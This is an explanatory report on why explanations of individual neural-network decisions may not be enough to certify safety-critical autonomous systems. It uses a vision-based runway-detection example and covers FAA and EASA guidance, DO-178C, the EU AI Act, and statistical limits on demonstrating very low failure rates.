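# Trust and explainability in safety-critical autonomous systems: why explanations may not be sufficient for certification

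## What explanation, trust and certification mean

A safety-critical autonomous system is a machine that does part of a task in which a mistake can kill people, such as landing an aircraft or steering a car. Many of the newer ones contain a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Nobody can tell from a network's code why it produced a particular output, so researchers have built methods that explain single decisions to the pilot, driver or operator. But the authority that approves the system needs to know whether it will fail rarely enough across all the conditions the approval covers. Engineers, regulators and philosophers disagree about how much explanations help determine this.

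### A network that finds the runway

Suppose an airliner uses a camera in its nose to guide its approach to a runway. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each image, and a conventional program calculates the aircraft's position from those corners and the runway's surveyed dimensions. A cockpit display shows the pilot the camera image and highlights the pixels that the network relied on.

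Most parts of such a system already exist. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the company Daedalean studied and flight-tested one for light aircraft. According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), it gives guidance cues to either the pilot or the autopilot. In the design that *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) sets out, machine learning only detects the corners and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Hand-written code then tracks the corners from frame to frame and calculates the position, while GPS and the radio beams of the instrument landing system provide separate position estimates. One motive for such systems is that the present equipment is expensive to install and maintain and reduces the number of landings per hour. Another, as *LARD* (2023) explains, is the prospect of airliners with a single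 pilot, who may not manage every landing task alone. As for the highlighting, *LARD 2.0* (2026), a later paper on landing images and benchmarks, cites a method for explaining what a visual landing system has detected.

Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that a runway seen from several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide, and that errors of more than two pixels in locating its corners can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of flight.

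### Explaining a decision and explaining a design

The highlighted pixels are a *decision explanation*, which is information given to a person about why a system produced one particular output. A *design explanation* is the developer's documented account of why each part of a system exists and which requirement it meets. For example, the developer might write that a routine in the hand-written tracking code compares each set of corners with the previous set because a requirement forbids the guidance from jumping faster than an aircraft can move. Engineers and the authority see this document, but the pilot never does. It applies to every image that the routine will ever process.

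The developer can document the network's training images, architecture and tests, but cannot give a reason for each of its learned numbers. Valentin and colleagues point out that engineers did not specify the network's behaviour, so they cannot directly trace it back to requirements in the usual way. Much of the appeal of decision explanations is that they seem to replace the design explanation that nobody can write.

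*Explainability* is the capability to provide either kind of explanation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines it in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper, as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, on how an application produces its results. The suitable level of detail depends on the audience. A developer can use facts about a model's inner workings that would not help a pilot at 200 feet.

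Highlighted pixels usually come from a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces for a model that people cannot interpret directly. One well-known method, LIME, hides parts of the image, runs the network on each altered copy, and fits a simple formula to the changes in the output. It then highlights the parts of the image with the largest weights in the formula. The formula only approximates the network, and only for inputs close to that one image, so the highlight can misrepresent what the network relied on even when the network identifies the runway correctly. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what determined the output.

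The problem does not arise with a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few measurements, because the explanation and the computation are the same thing. The tracking code is nearly this readable, but the runway detector is not. Valentin and colleagues think it is not yet feasible to fully explain every decision a modern network makes.

Even a faithful explanation would not show whether the network's output is accurate. If the network relies on the runway's pixels, the explanation highlights them whether the predicted corners are exact or three pixels off.

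### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a system in a risky situation. *Trustworthiness* is the set of properties that justify depending on it. Either can exist without the other. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate (2021) argues in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* that this news might well have reassured passengers but was irrelevant to regulators. EASA makes the same distinction for a public survey on AI in aviation, whose results will not decide whether a system gets approval, according to money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*

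Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well when people use it correctly, dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and is dependably used correctly by the people it is meant to work with. A self-driving car that requires its driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom fails the third condition, however good its software is. A pilot and an automated landing system also form a *human-machine team*, a person and an automated system that share a task and can each affect the outcome. The system's trustworthiness therefore depends partly on how pilots respond to its guidance.

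The team needs the pilot to show *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose that in haze the network marks a taxiway parallel to the runway. A pilot who continues towards the taxiway shows *over-reliance* by following the system when it is wrong. A pilot who breaks off a good approach because the highlights look odd makes the opposite mistake, which uses extra fuel and adds a manoeuvre with its own risks. A general increase in trust cannot fix both mistakes, because it makes pilots more likely to follow bad guidance as well as good. The highlight helps only if it looks different when the guidance is wrong. It might for the taxiway, because the bright pixels would lie on the wrong strip of tarmac, but a pilot would have little chance of seeing the difference if the marked corners were two pixels out.

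### How an aircraft gets its certificate

*Certification* is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety requirements that apply to it. The applicant is the manufacturer, or a company that wants to modify an existing aircraft. The FAA decides in the United States and EASA in the European Union. Before a design, called a type, enters service, they approve it together with the conditions and procedures under which crews may operate it and mechanics must maintain it. They would review a runway-finding network as part of a new type or as a change to an approved one. Authorities continue to monitor types in service and can order changes, but they do not approve individual landings.

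The applicant has to show compliance to the authority's satisfaction. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to do this for the systems of large aircraft. The applicant lists the failure conditions, meaning the effects that failures or errors could have on the aircraft and the people in or near it, taking into account the phase of flight and adverse conditions such as weather. Each failure condition has a severity class, which determines how often it is allowed to occur.

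| Severity class | Typical effect | How often it may occur | Average probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | One or more times in the life of each aircraft | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Several times in the life of a number of aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
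| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The probability is averaged over the whole life of the aircraft type by dividing the predicted number of occurrences on all its aircraft by the total hours they will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. At the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷, a given failure condition would occur about nine times. At the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹, the expected number is 0.09. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the catastrophic limit from a goal of less than one accident per ten million hours for all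 systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed only a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The severity of a failure depends partly on how the airline uses the network. The effect may be minor if the network fails to detect the runway in clear weather, the guidance goes blank, and the pilot lands by eye. It may be catastrophic if an autopilot in fog follows misplaced runway corners and no warning appears, and the permitted frequency is then a million times lower. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable the applicant believes it is. A landing in fog would therefore need a second, independent source of guidance or a reliable check on the first.

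Engineers can use past experience to estimate how often bearings will wear out or chips will burn out. Design mistakes have no such failure rate. They are present from the start and cause failures only under particular conditions. When a system is too complex to test in every state, the FAA therefore accepts *development assurance*, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The *assurance level* expresses how rigorous this work must be, based on the severity of a possible malfunction. Under the usual industry scheme, level A applies to catastrophic failures and level D to minor ones. Higher levels require more checks, some of which must be done by someone who did not do the original work.

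Certification relies heavily on design explanations, which let a reviewer trace each piece of software back to a requirement. For neural networks, EASA proposes a substitute called learning assurance, which focuses on the training data, the learning process and how well the model performs on data it has not seen. Learning assurance has a short track record. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would not initially accept machine-learning components at levels A and B, which rules out a runway detector whose function requires either level.

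The applicant can assemble this evidence into an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the landing system, the case might combine test results, design explanations, an analysis of the backup guidance and a description of the *runtime monitor*. This separate component checks the system in operation and can reject its output or switch to a backup. A simple monitor could reject any four corners that do not form the outline of the expected runway.

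### Why explaining decisions may not be enough

The central claim is that decision explanations are not sufficient for certification, even when they are faithful and the pilot understands them well. A decision explanation covers one output for one person at one moment, while certification has to cover all outputs in the approved conditions before service begins. These conditions are the component's *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work. For the runway detector, they are a list of airports, a range of distances and angles, and certain kinds of light and weather. In a discussion paper for a 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system does its intended job safely and reliably within its declared operational domain.

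The difference in scope matters because two networks can have identical, true explanations and still fail at different rates. For example, two networks could both find the runway in every image of a long test campaign by relying on the painted markings at its near end. A perfectly faithful explanation method would produce the same highlights for both. But when thin snow covers the markings, one network might fall back on the edges of the runway while the other places the runway's corners in a field. Their failure rates would then differ, and nobody could have worked out either rate from the test campaign's explanations alone.

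A developer can generate explanations before the flight by running the explanation method over many thousands of recorded approaches, then give the results to the certification authority. These results are evidence from a sample, so their weight depends on how well the sample covers the operational design domain, whether the explanations are faithful, and whether anyone can tell a dangerous highlight from a harmless one.

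A more ambitious reply is that a good enough explanation would reveal a mechanism that holds for every image. Valentin and colleagues take a step in this direction by examining what a landing network represents internally, although they seek only conditions that a sound model must meet, not a complete account. If such work succeeded, it would inform the authority about the whole model. It would then serve as a design explanation, so it would avoid the central claim without refuting it.

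In June 2026 EASA opened a proposed third issue of its concept paper for comment. This issue also covers operations in which the human user is remote or not present (EASA, 2026). The authority still has to make its finding when nobody is there to receive an explanation of a decision.

Explanations can be useful even if they are not sufficient for certification. A highlight on a taxiway may help a pilot save an approach, and a developer who sees that a network responds to haze instead of the runway can retrain it. Tate holds that explanations are useful precisely when they improve appropriate reliance or increase confidence in the claims of an assurance case. They can also support that case through the pilot's response to them. But if a safety analysis counts on the crew to catch a failure, the applicant must verify, under the FAA circular, that the system really gives the indication, that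 crews will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. A highlight on the display does not by itself establish any of this for misplaced corners.

Explanations can be necessary for certification without being sufficient. EASA calls explainability a key property that any safety-related AI system should possess. This is consistent with the central claim, because a system can meet a necessary requirement and still lack most of what certification requires. The FAA takes a similar view of its own probability targets, saying that a design that meets them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

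## What aviation and road-vehicle rules ask of explanations

Certification authorities wanted developers to explain their designs long before anyone proposed putting a neural network in an airliner, and the usual method for approving airborne software depends on those explanations. Machine learning disrupts that method, and the American and European authorities have responded differently.

### Tracing conventional software

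The method takes its name, DO-178C, from a standard that the American body RTCA published in December 2011. Its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C. A developer who follows the standard writes down what the software must do, in increasing detail, and links each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. For the tracking routine in the landing system, the chain might run like this:

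1. The system requirement is that the guidance must not jump faster than an aircraft can move.
2. A high-level software requirement makes this precise: reject any runway corner that has moved more than, say, 12 pixels since the previous frame.
3. Low-level requirements describe the calculation for each corner, down to the comparison and the warning flag.
4. A programmer writes a few lines of code for each low-level requirement.
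5. A tester feeds in movements of 11, 12 and 13 pixels and compares the results with answers written down beforehand.

A reviewer can follow the links down from each requirement to check that it was implemented in code and tested, or up from any line of code to find out why it is there. If a line serves no requirement, the developer either removes it or writes the missing requirement and has safety engineers assess it.

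Testers also measure how much of the code their tests run. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the routine rejects a corner if it has moved too far and the previous frame was valid. Three tests are then enough: a large movement after a valid frame, a small movement after a valid frame, and a large movement after an invalid one. Code the tests never reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or something that should not be in the program. The number of objectives the developer must meet rises from 26 at level D to 71 at level A.

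None of this involves telling the pilot why the routine rejected a particular corner. For large aircraft, the FAA separately requires that equipment behave predictably and unambiguously where its behaviour matters to the crew's work, and that the crew be able to intervene. A pilot can learn in training how such equipment behaves and does not need a new explanation on each approach.

### Why learning breaks the links

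The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, starts from the assumption behind this method, which is that a designer can explain every aspect of a design. The FAA does not think such explanations extend readily to a system that learned its task. A developer can require the landing network to find the runway's corners within two pixels in light haze, but cannot derive the value of a single weight from that requirement. The learned weights take the place of the low-level requirements but specify only arithmetic.

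Engineers can still trace the code and the chip that run a neural network back to the network's mathematical definition, so they can find a faulty multiplication routine in the usual way. The FAA calls this part of the work entirely traditional. But engineers cannot trace the network's weights back to the task it is meant to perform.

Coverage measurements also become much less informative. The code that runs a typical image network consists of short loops that multiply, add and compare numbers. Processing a handful of images will run every line of it, even if the training set contained no haze. Engineers face a similar difficulty in failure analysis, where they list the ways a part can go wrong and trace the effects through the aircraft. The FAA warns that the abnormal behaviour of a learned component may not be identifiable, and suggests extensive stress tests of the component, then further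 tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

The FAA is exploring the *Overarching Properties*, a framework it developed with NASA and industry, as a way to organise the evidence. The developer of a system argues that it has three general properties, rather than completing a fixed list of activities. The rigour of the argument depends on the risk. C. Michael Holloway of NASA has written the main account of the framework.

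*Intent* means that the written definition of the system's behaviour captures what is wanted. A definition of the landing network could fail here if it ignored runways whose usable part begins beyond the start of the tarmac. The network might then mark exactly the corners specified and guide the aircraft to the wrong point. *Correctness* means that the system does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything in the system that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

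The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Under DO-178C, a reviewer finds unrequired parts of conventional code by tracing each line up to a requirement. This is harder with a network, which might have learned to mark corners on any long grey strip, including a motorway, without having a separate part labelled "motorway" for the reviewer to find. Explanation methods might help to uncover such behaviour, and the FAA names the explainability of AI systems as a subject for research but does not require it. The roadmap's dated research plan has entries for aberrant behaviour, system-level testing, numerical analysis and training methods, but none for explainability.

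The FAA also proposes that industry write a standard for validating some learned components as black boxes, which means judging them by their inputs and outputs. Such a standard would allow approval without an explanation of the network's internals. The FAA wants to study three uses of learned components. Black-box validation is easiest to accept for the first, in which a network replaces equations that are too slow to solve in flight, because engineers can solve the equations on the ground and compare the answers. The other two uses, recognising features of an image and perceiving the surroundings, have no equation to check against. The landing network falls into this second group.

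ACAS X, the newest family of collision-avoidance systems, is a partial precedent already in service. The FAA points out that it uses risk models developed through machine learning, whereas people designed its predecessor's logic scenario by scenario. Engineers gave an optimisation program a model of how aircraft move and penalties for collisions and needless alerts, and the program calculated tables of the best advice for each situation. Nobody wrote the table entries by hand, but people can read the model and the penalties, so the designers could explain much more than the developer of an image network can.

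The FAA wants pilots to understand the modes, operation and malfunctions of cockpit automation. It treats this as an ordinary human-factors matter unless AI adds a risk that other automation lacks, so it sees no general need for a new requirement to explain AI outputs. It also avoids speaking of trust in AI or describing AI as a crew member.

The FAA's roadmap mainly covers *learned* systems, whose weights no longer change in service, and gives lower priority to systems that continue to learn in flight. The FAA plans to begin with functions whose failure has minor effects and to settle the criteria for each project with its applicant. In 2024 it thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years. It scheduled drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo for the end of that year. The statement would tell applicants to disclose their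 use of AI early and discuss a path to certification, and the memo would list points for that discussion. Position papers on particular uses were due in early 2026, but advisory circulars, which describe accepted ways to comply, had no date. The roadmap refers to an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the revocation did not affect the aircraft regulations on which the FAA's strategy is based.

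### Explainability beside learning assurance

EASA (2026) describes the same problem more cautiously, telling other authorities that the behaviour of a data-driven system may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level. Its remedy, learning assurance, scrutinises the data and the training instead. Aviation Today (2021) reported that when EASA first proposed the idea, it said the main challenge was to guarantee that a system trained on samples performs adequately on data it encounters only in operation.

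For the runway detector, a developer would first declare the operational design domain and show that the training images represent it. The developer would then measure the detector's errors on a separate set of images kept for the final test. Further tests would check that small disturbances, such as glare or a raindrop on the lens, do not move the detected corners too far. Finally, the network has to perform as well on the flight computer as it did in the laboratory.

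mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of EASA's proposed third issue, reports that the agency calls the declared operating conditions a "proxy" for traceability. The proxy is weaker than the original. Under DO-178C a reviewer can ask which requirement a line of code serves. Here the reviewer can ask whether an image fell within the conditions that the developer declared and tested, and the answer may be yes for an image in which the corners are badly wrong. Much therefore depends on how thoroughly the tests covered those conditions. EASA accepts, according to the essay, that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to limit and manage the uncertainty that remains.

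Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper divides explainability between two chapters. The chapter on AI assurance covers learning assurance and *development and post-operation explainability*, which serves engineers, certification staff and investigators. The chapter on human factors covers *operational explainability*, which serves the person using the system. The highlighted pixels in the cockpit would come under operational explainability, and a study of the same highlights across thousands of recorded approaches would come under the development kind.

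EASA does expect some explanations to support the assurance of the network, in addition to the work on data and performance. That work takes up 38 pages of Issue 2, while each kind of explainability takes up about eight. Page counts are weak evidence of importance, but EASA separated the subjects deliberately. It lists limits to human comprehension as one challenge among several, with separate entries for unrepresentative data, robustness and unintended behaviour, so a developer who solved the comprehension problem would still have to deal with the others.

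The questions EASA suggests authorities ask applicants follow the same division. Under AI assurance, an authority would ask how the applicant selected the data and verified that the model performs adequately, copes with disturbances and generalises to new cases. Explanations are covered under the human role, along with alerts, override and training. EASA adds that merely placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and that the expected human role has to be realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

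In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the proposed rules, the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, calls black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants AI certified to the same standards as every other system. Taken literally, the demand to understand the processing would exclude most current image networks, however well they performed. EASA's framework admits deep networks under conditions, and the FAA envisages black-box validation, so neither authority has adopted the association's position. But DO-178C already requires this kind of understanding for conventional software, so EASA has to justify accepting less of it and making up the difference with data and tests.

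### Levels of authority and levels of assurance

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have over a task. Level 0 covers systems that process information in the background without dealing directly with a user. The higher levels have sub-levels, which Halldale and mefby describe. Applied to landing, they might look like this:

| AI level | Role of the system | Possible landing system |
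|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the person perceives | Marks the runway on a display while the pilot flies |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Recommends breaking off the approach |
| 2A | Carries out actions towards the person's goal, under supervision | Guides the autopilot while the pilot watches and can override |
| 2B | Shares a goal and an understanding of the situation with the person | Divides the tasks of the approach with the pilot and revises the division as conditions change |
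| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person at a distance can step in when alerted | Lands a cargo drone and alerts a remote supervisor if the runway is blocked |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | Lands the drone with nobody supervising |

People have less opportunity to use operational explanations at the levels towards the bottom of the table. A pilot at Level 1A can compare the highlight with the view through the windscreen. At Level 3A, a remote supervisor may see the explanation only after an alert, and at Level 3B no one sees it until after the flight. For Level 3B, according to mefby, EASA proposes an independent oversight system that imitates a watchful human. This system would also need assurance.

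The AI level is separate from the A-to-D assurance level. A display that only assists the pilot is at AI Level 1 even if a misleading picture could contribute to a fatal accident. EASA's initial refusal to accept machine learning at assurance levels A and B can therefore exclude an AI Level 1 assistant while allowing a more independent system whose failures do little harm.

EASA told Halldale that its current proposal initially restricts how critical AI systems may be and forbids them to continue learning in operation. This keeps the principle of the 2024 exclusion, but EASA gave no assurance levels, so it is unclear whether the line still falls between B and C.

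According to mefby, under the proposed third issue, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one if an EASA board agrees. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a set floor. If this rule and the 2024 exclusion applied together, a component that would normally need level B might qualify at level C, while one that needed level A would remain excluded. To justify the reduction, the applicant would have to use operational evidence to estimate the accidents avoided, and explanations of the network's decisions would not supply that estimate.

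The system's architecture can also lower the assurance level a network needs. Under ARP4754, the usual industry guidelines for aircraft systems, the required level depends partly on what else protects the aircraft. If two independent parts would both have to fail before a catastrophe, the developer may build one at level A and the other at level C. A conventional monitor at level A might thus allow a network at level C to take part in a highly critical function. The FAA asks why, if the backup can guarantee safe performance, it is not the primary system. A developer might answer that the backup is safe but less capable. For example, it could command a climb away from every doubtful runway, which would reliably prevent a crash on the wrong one but would be impractical for an airline.

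In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway-overrun alerts as the likely first approvals, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Both fit a cautious start because they can help a crew without taking control of the flight. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at AI Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050.

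### The state of the drafts

The concept paper is not binding law, but EASA already applies its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a product with novel features that existing rules do not cover. An applicant who wants a learned component approved therefore has to take the paper into account.

EASA took the first formal step towards general rules on 10 November 2025, when it published NPA 2025-07. A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a draft that EASA opens to public comment. This one proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation, which EASA says is a response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and the two most common forms of machine learning: supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples.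 EASA has left reinforcement learning and generative systems for later, according to its announcement in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

The proposal still gives explainability a separate role. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes one stated aim as systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". EASA told Halldale that operational explainability and human-centred design should help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. For the system itself, organisations would have to show that their data represent the operating conditions, keep training and test data independent, define measurable performance indicators and monitor for deviations in service.

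The first NPA is generic, and EASA planned a second for 2026 to connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation. In EASA's terms of reference, these range from air traffic control and crew licensing to aerodromes and ground handling. The agency's summary of its work for the September 2026 conference includes the first NPA and the proposed third issue of the concept paper, but no second NPA. The third issue, on which comments closed on 12 August 2026, extends the guidance to AI Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places this phase of rulemaking and further study between 2024 and 2027.

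EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE are still writing the industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that would tell developers in detail how to comply. Their joint group published a statement of concerns about AI in aviation in 2021. In June 2026 the standard was still due at the end of the year, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The FAA is supporting the work, and EASA intends to use the result to complete its guidance on how applicants can comply. Until then, applicants and authorities have to negotiate much of how to show compliance project by project.

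### Road vehicles

Carmakers face a similar technical problem under a different approval system. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the federal safety standards, so no authority has to accept a design explanation before the first sale. In the European Union, an approval authority examines each vehicle type. Developers in both places use voluntary standards to organise their safety evidence.

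ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system in which nothing has broken. For example, a pedestrian detector may work as designed and still miss a person carrying a ladder. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tries to shrink both hazardous groups, known and unknown, then argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Explanations can help turn an unknown hazard into a known one, for example by revealing that the detector relies on a pedestrian's outline, but they cannot show how many unknown hazards are left.

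UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, much like the assurance case in aviation, and lists the subjects the case must address, but leaves the choice of technology and much of the evidence to the developer. Because these vehicles have no driver to receive an explanation, the safety argument has to rest on the vehicle's design, testing and performance in service. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. ELISA also mentions ISO 22440, a draft on AI and functional safety, which has an appendix on approving AI tools that engineers use during development.

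### The duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers transparency, human oversight and accuracy in separate articles. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret and properly use its output. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, "where applicable", what information it can provide to explain its output. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, resisting automatic reliance on it, and overriding or stopping it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life.

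A provider cannot meet the Act's accuracy duty (Article 15) by meeting its transparency duty (Article 13), because clear explanations do not make wrong outputs accurate. An accurate network would still fail the transparency duty if its users could not interpret its output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions that significantly affect them, such as a loan refusal, but this right has nothing to do with certifying a machine.

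These articles apply to aircraft and cars indirectly. Both remain under their own safety laws, but the European institutions must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they make new rules under those laws. Article 108 sets out this duty for aviation, and EASA's current rulemaking is the response. Waller sets Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 beside the ethics objectives of EASA's framework and shows over-reliance moved from ethics to human factors. The comparison omits Article 15, presumably because accuracy belongs to the work on AI assurance.

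An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For an aircraft manufacturer, the date EASA's own rules take effect will matter more.

The Act also helps explain why EASA gives explainability more prominence than the FAA does. European policy treats transparency as both an ethical and a technical matter, and EASA's Issue 2 includes an aviation version of an EU ethics questionnaire, with separate parts on transparency and technical robustness. The FAA leaves the ethical use of AI outside its roadmap. The two agencies could therefore agree on what makes a landing system safe but still differ on what its developer has to explain.

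That limits what anyone can infer from their rules. The documents show that the FAA and EASA want evidence of performance however good the explanations are, and applicants have to plan to provide it, but they don't prove that the agencies are right to want it or that learning assurance will be enough. The FAA says that the types of evidence needed for AI safety "are not predetermined", and EASA has no service record at levels A and B to test its approach against.

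## How much explained decisions can show about failure rates

The statistical argument for the agencies' position predates neural networks. Catastrophic failures must be so rare that nobody can observe enough landings to measure the failure rate, and explaining each landing does not increase the number observed.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose the landing system misleads the pilot on a fraction p of approaches, and each approach is an independent trial. The chance of one approach without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n good approaches wants to rule out failure rates of p or more. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means that a system that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record:

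(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is almost exactly −p. The tester therefore needs about 3/p approaches without a failure.

If we assume for simplicity that an aircraft makes one approach per flight hour, the limits for minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic failures require about 3,000, 300,000, 30 million and 3 billion failure-free hours, respectively. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years of nonstop flying by one aircraft. The example fleet of 1,000 aircraft, which flies 90 million hours over its service life, would need 33 service lives to reach that total.

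*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% classical confidence describes how hard the test would have been for a bad system to pass. It is not the probability that the system is good, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

The rule also describes the best case, a test with no failures. A single failure raises the requirement from about 3/p to about 4.7/p. If the developer then retrains the network to fix the problem, the earlier approaches no longer count in the simple calculation, because the software tested must be the same version that the claim covers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states this condition explicitly.

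### Ten thousand explained approaches

Suppose the developer draws 10,000 approaches at random from real operations and runs an explanation method on each. An infallible reviewer judges all of them sound: the corners are right, and the highlighted pixels lie on the runway. By the 3/p rule, this bounds the failure rate at about 3 in 10,000. That bound is low enough for a minor failure, but 30 times too high for a major one and 300,000 times too high for a catastrophic one.

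The explanations make the review stricter because the reviewer can check the network's reasons as well as the corners it found. The reviewer can object, for example, if the network found the right corners by relying on a row of hangars that happens to stand beside that runway. The clean record therefore puts an upper bound on the combined rate of wrong outputs and bad reasons, but that bound is still 3 in 10,000 because it depends only on the number of approaches. If thin snow covers the markings on one approach in a million, there is a 99% chance that the sample contains no such approach for the reviewer to object to.

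Real reviewers make mistakes, and one who overlooks half of the unsound decisions can support a bound of only 6 in 10,000. Reviewing 3 billion approaches at a minute each would take 25,000 people one year.

Counting video frames instead of approaches adds little evidence about the failure rate. A camera may record thousands of images on one approach, but they share the same runway, time of day and weather, so 10,000 frames from 20 approaches are closer to 20 independent trials than to 10,000. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, make the same point about the successive decisions of a self-driving car's safety monitor, which are approximately independent at best.

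The reviewer could also search for strange explanations instead of sampling at random. Engineers should do this because it is a sensible way to find faults. But decisions chosen for their strange explanations do not represent ordinary flying, so the developer cannot calculate a failure rate from them as it could from a random sample.

### What the classic studies found

Two papers published in 1993 made this case for ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long a tester would expect to wait for one failure of a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. The wait is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Their target is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and they calculated the wait for a failure rather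 than the number of failure-free hours needed, but these differences don't change the conclusion that testing would take too long.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also considered whether testers could make up for the missing tests by extrapolating from how a program improves as bugs are removed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the target. Testers would need about 340,000 years to encounter the last of them.

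Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini use a Bayesian argument, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, compares the roughly 10⁵ hours that a manufacturer can test with the roughly 10⁹ hours that all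 aircraft of a type will fly. If the tests produce no failures, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that the aircraft will fly all those hours without one.

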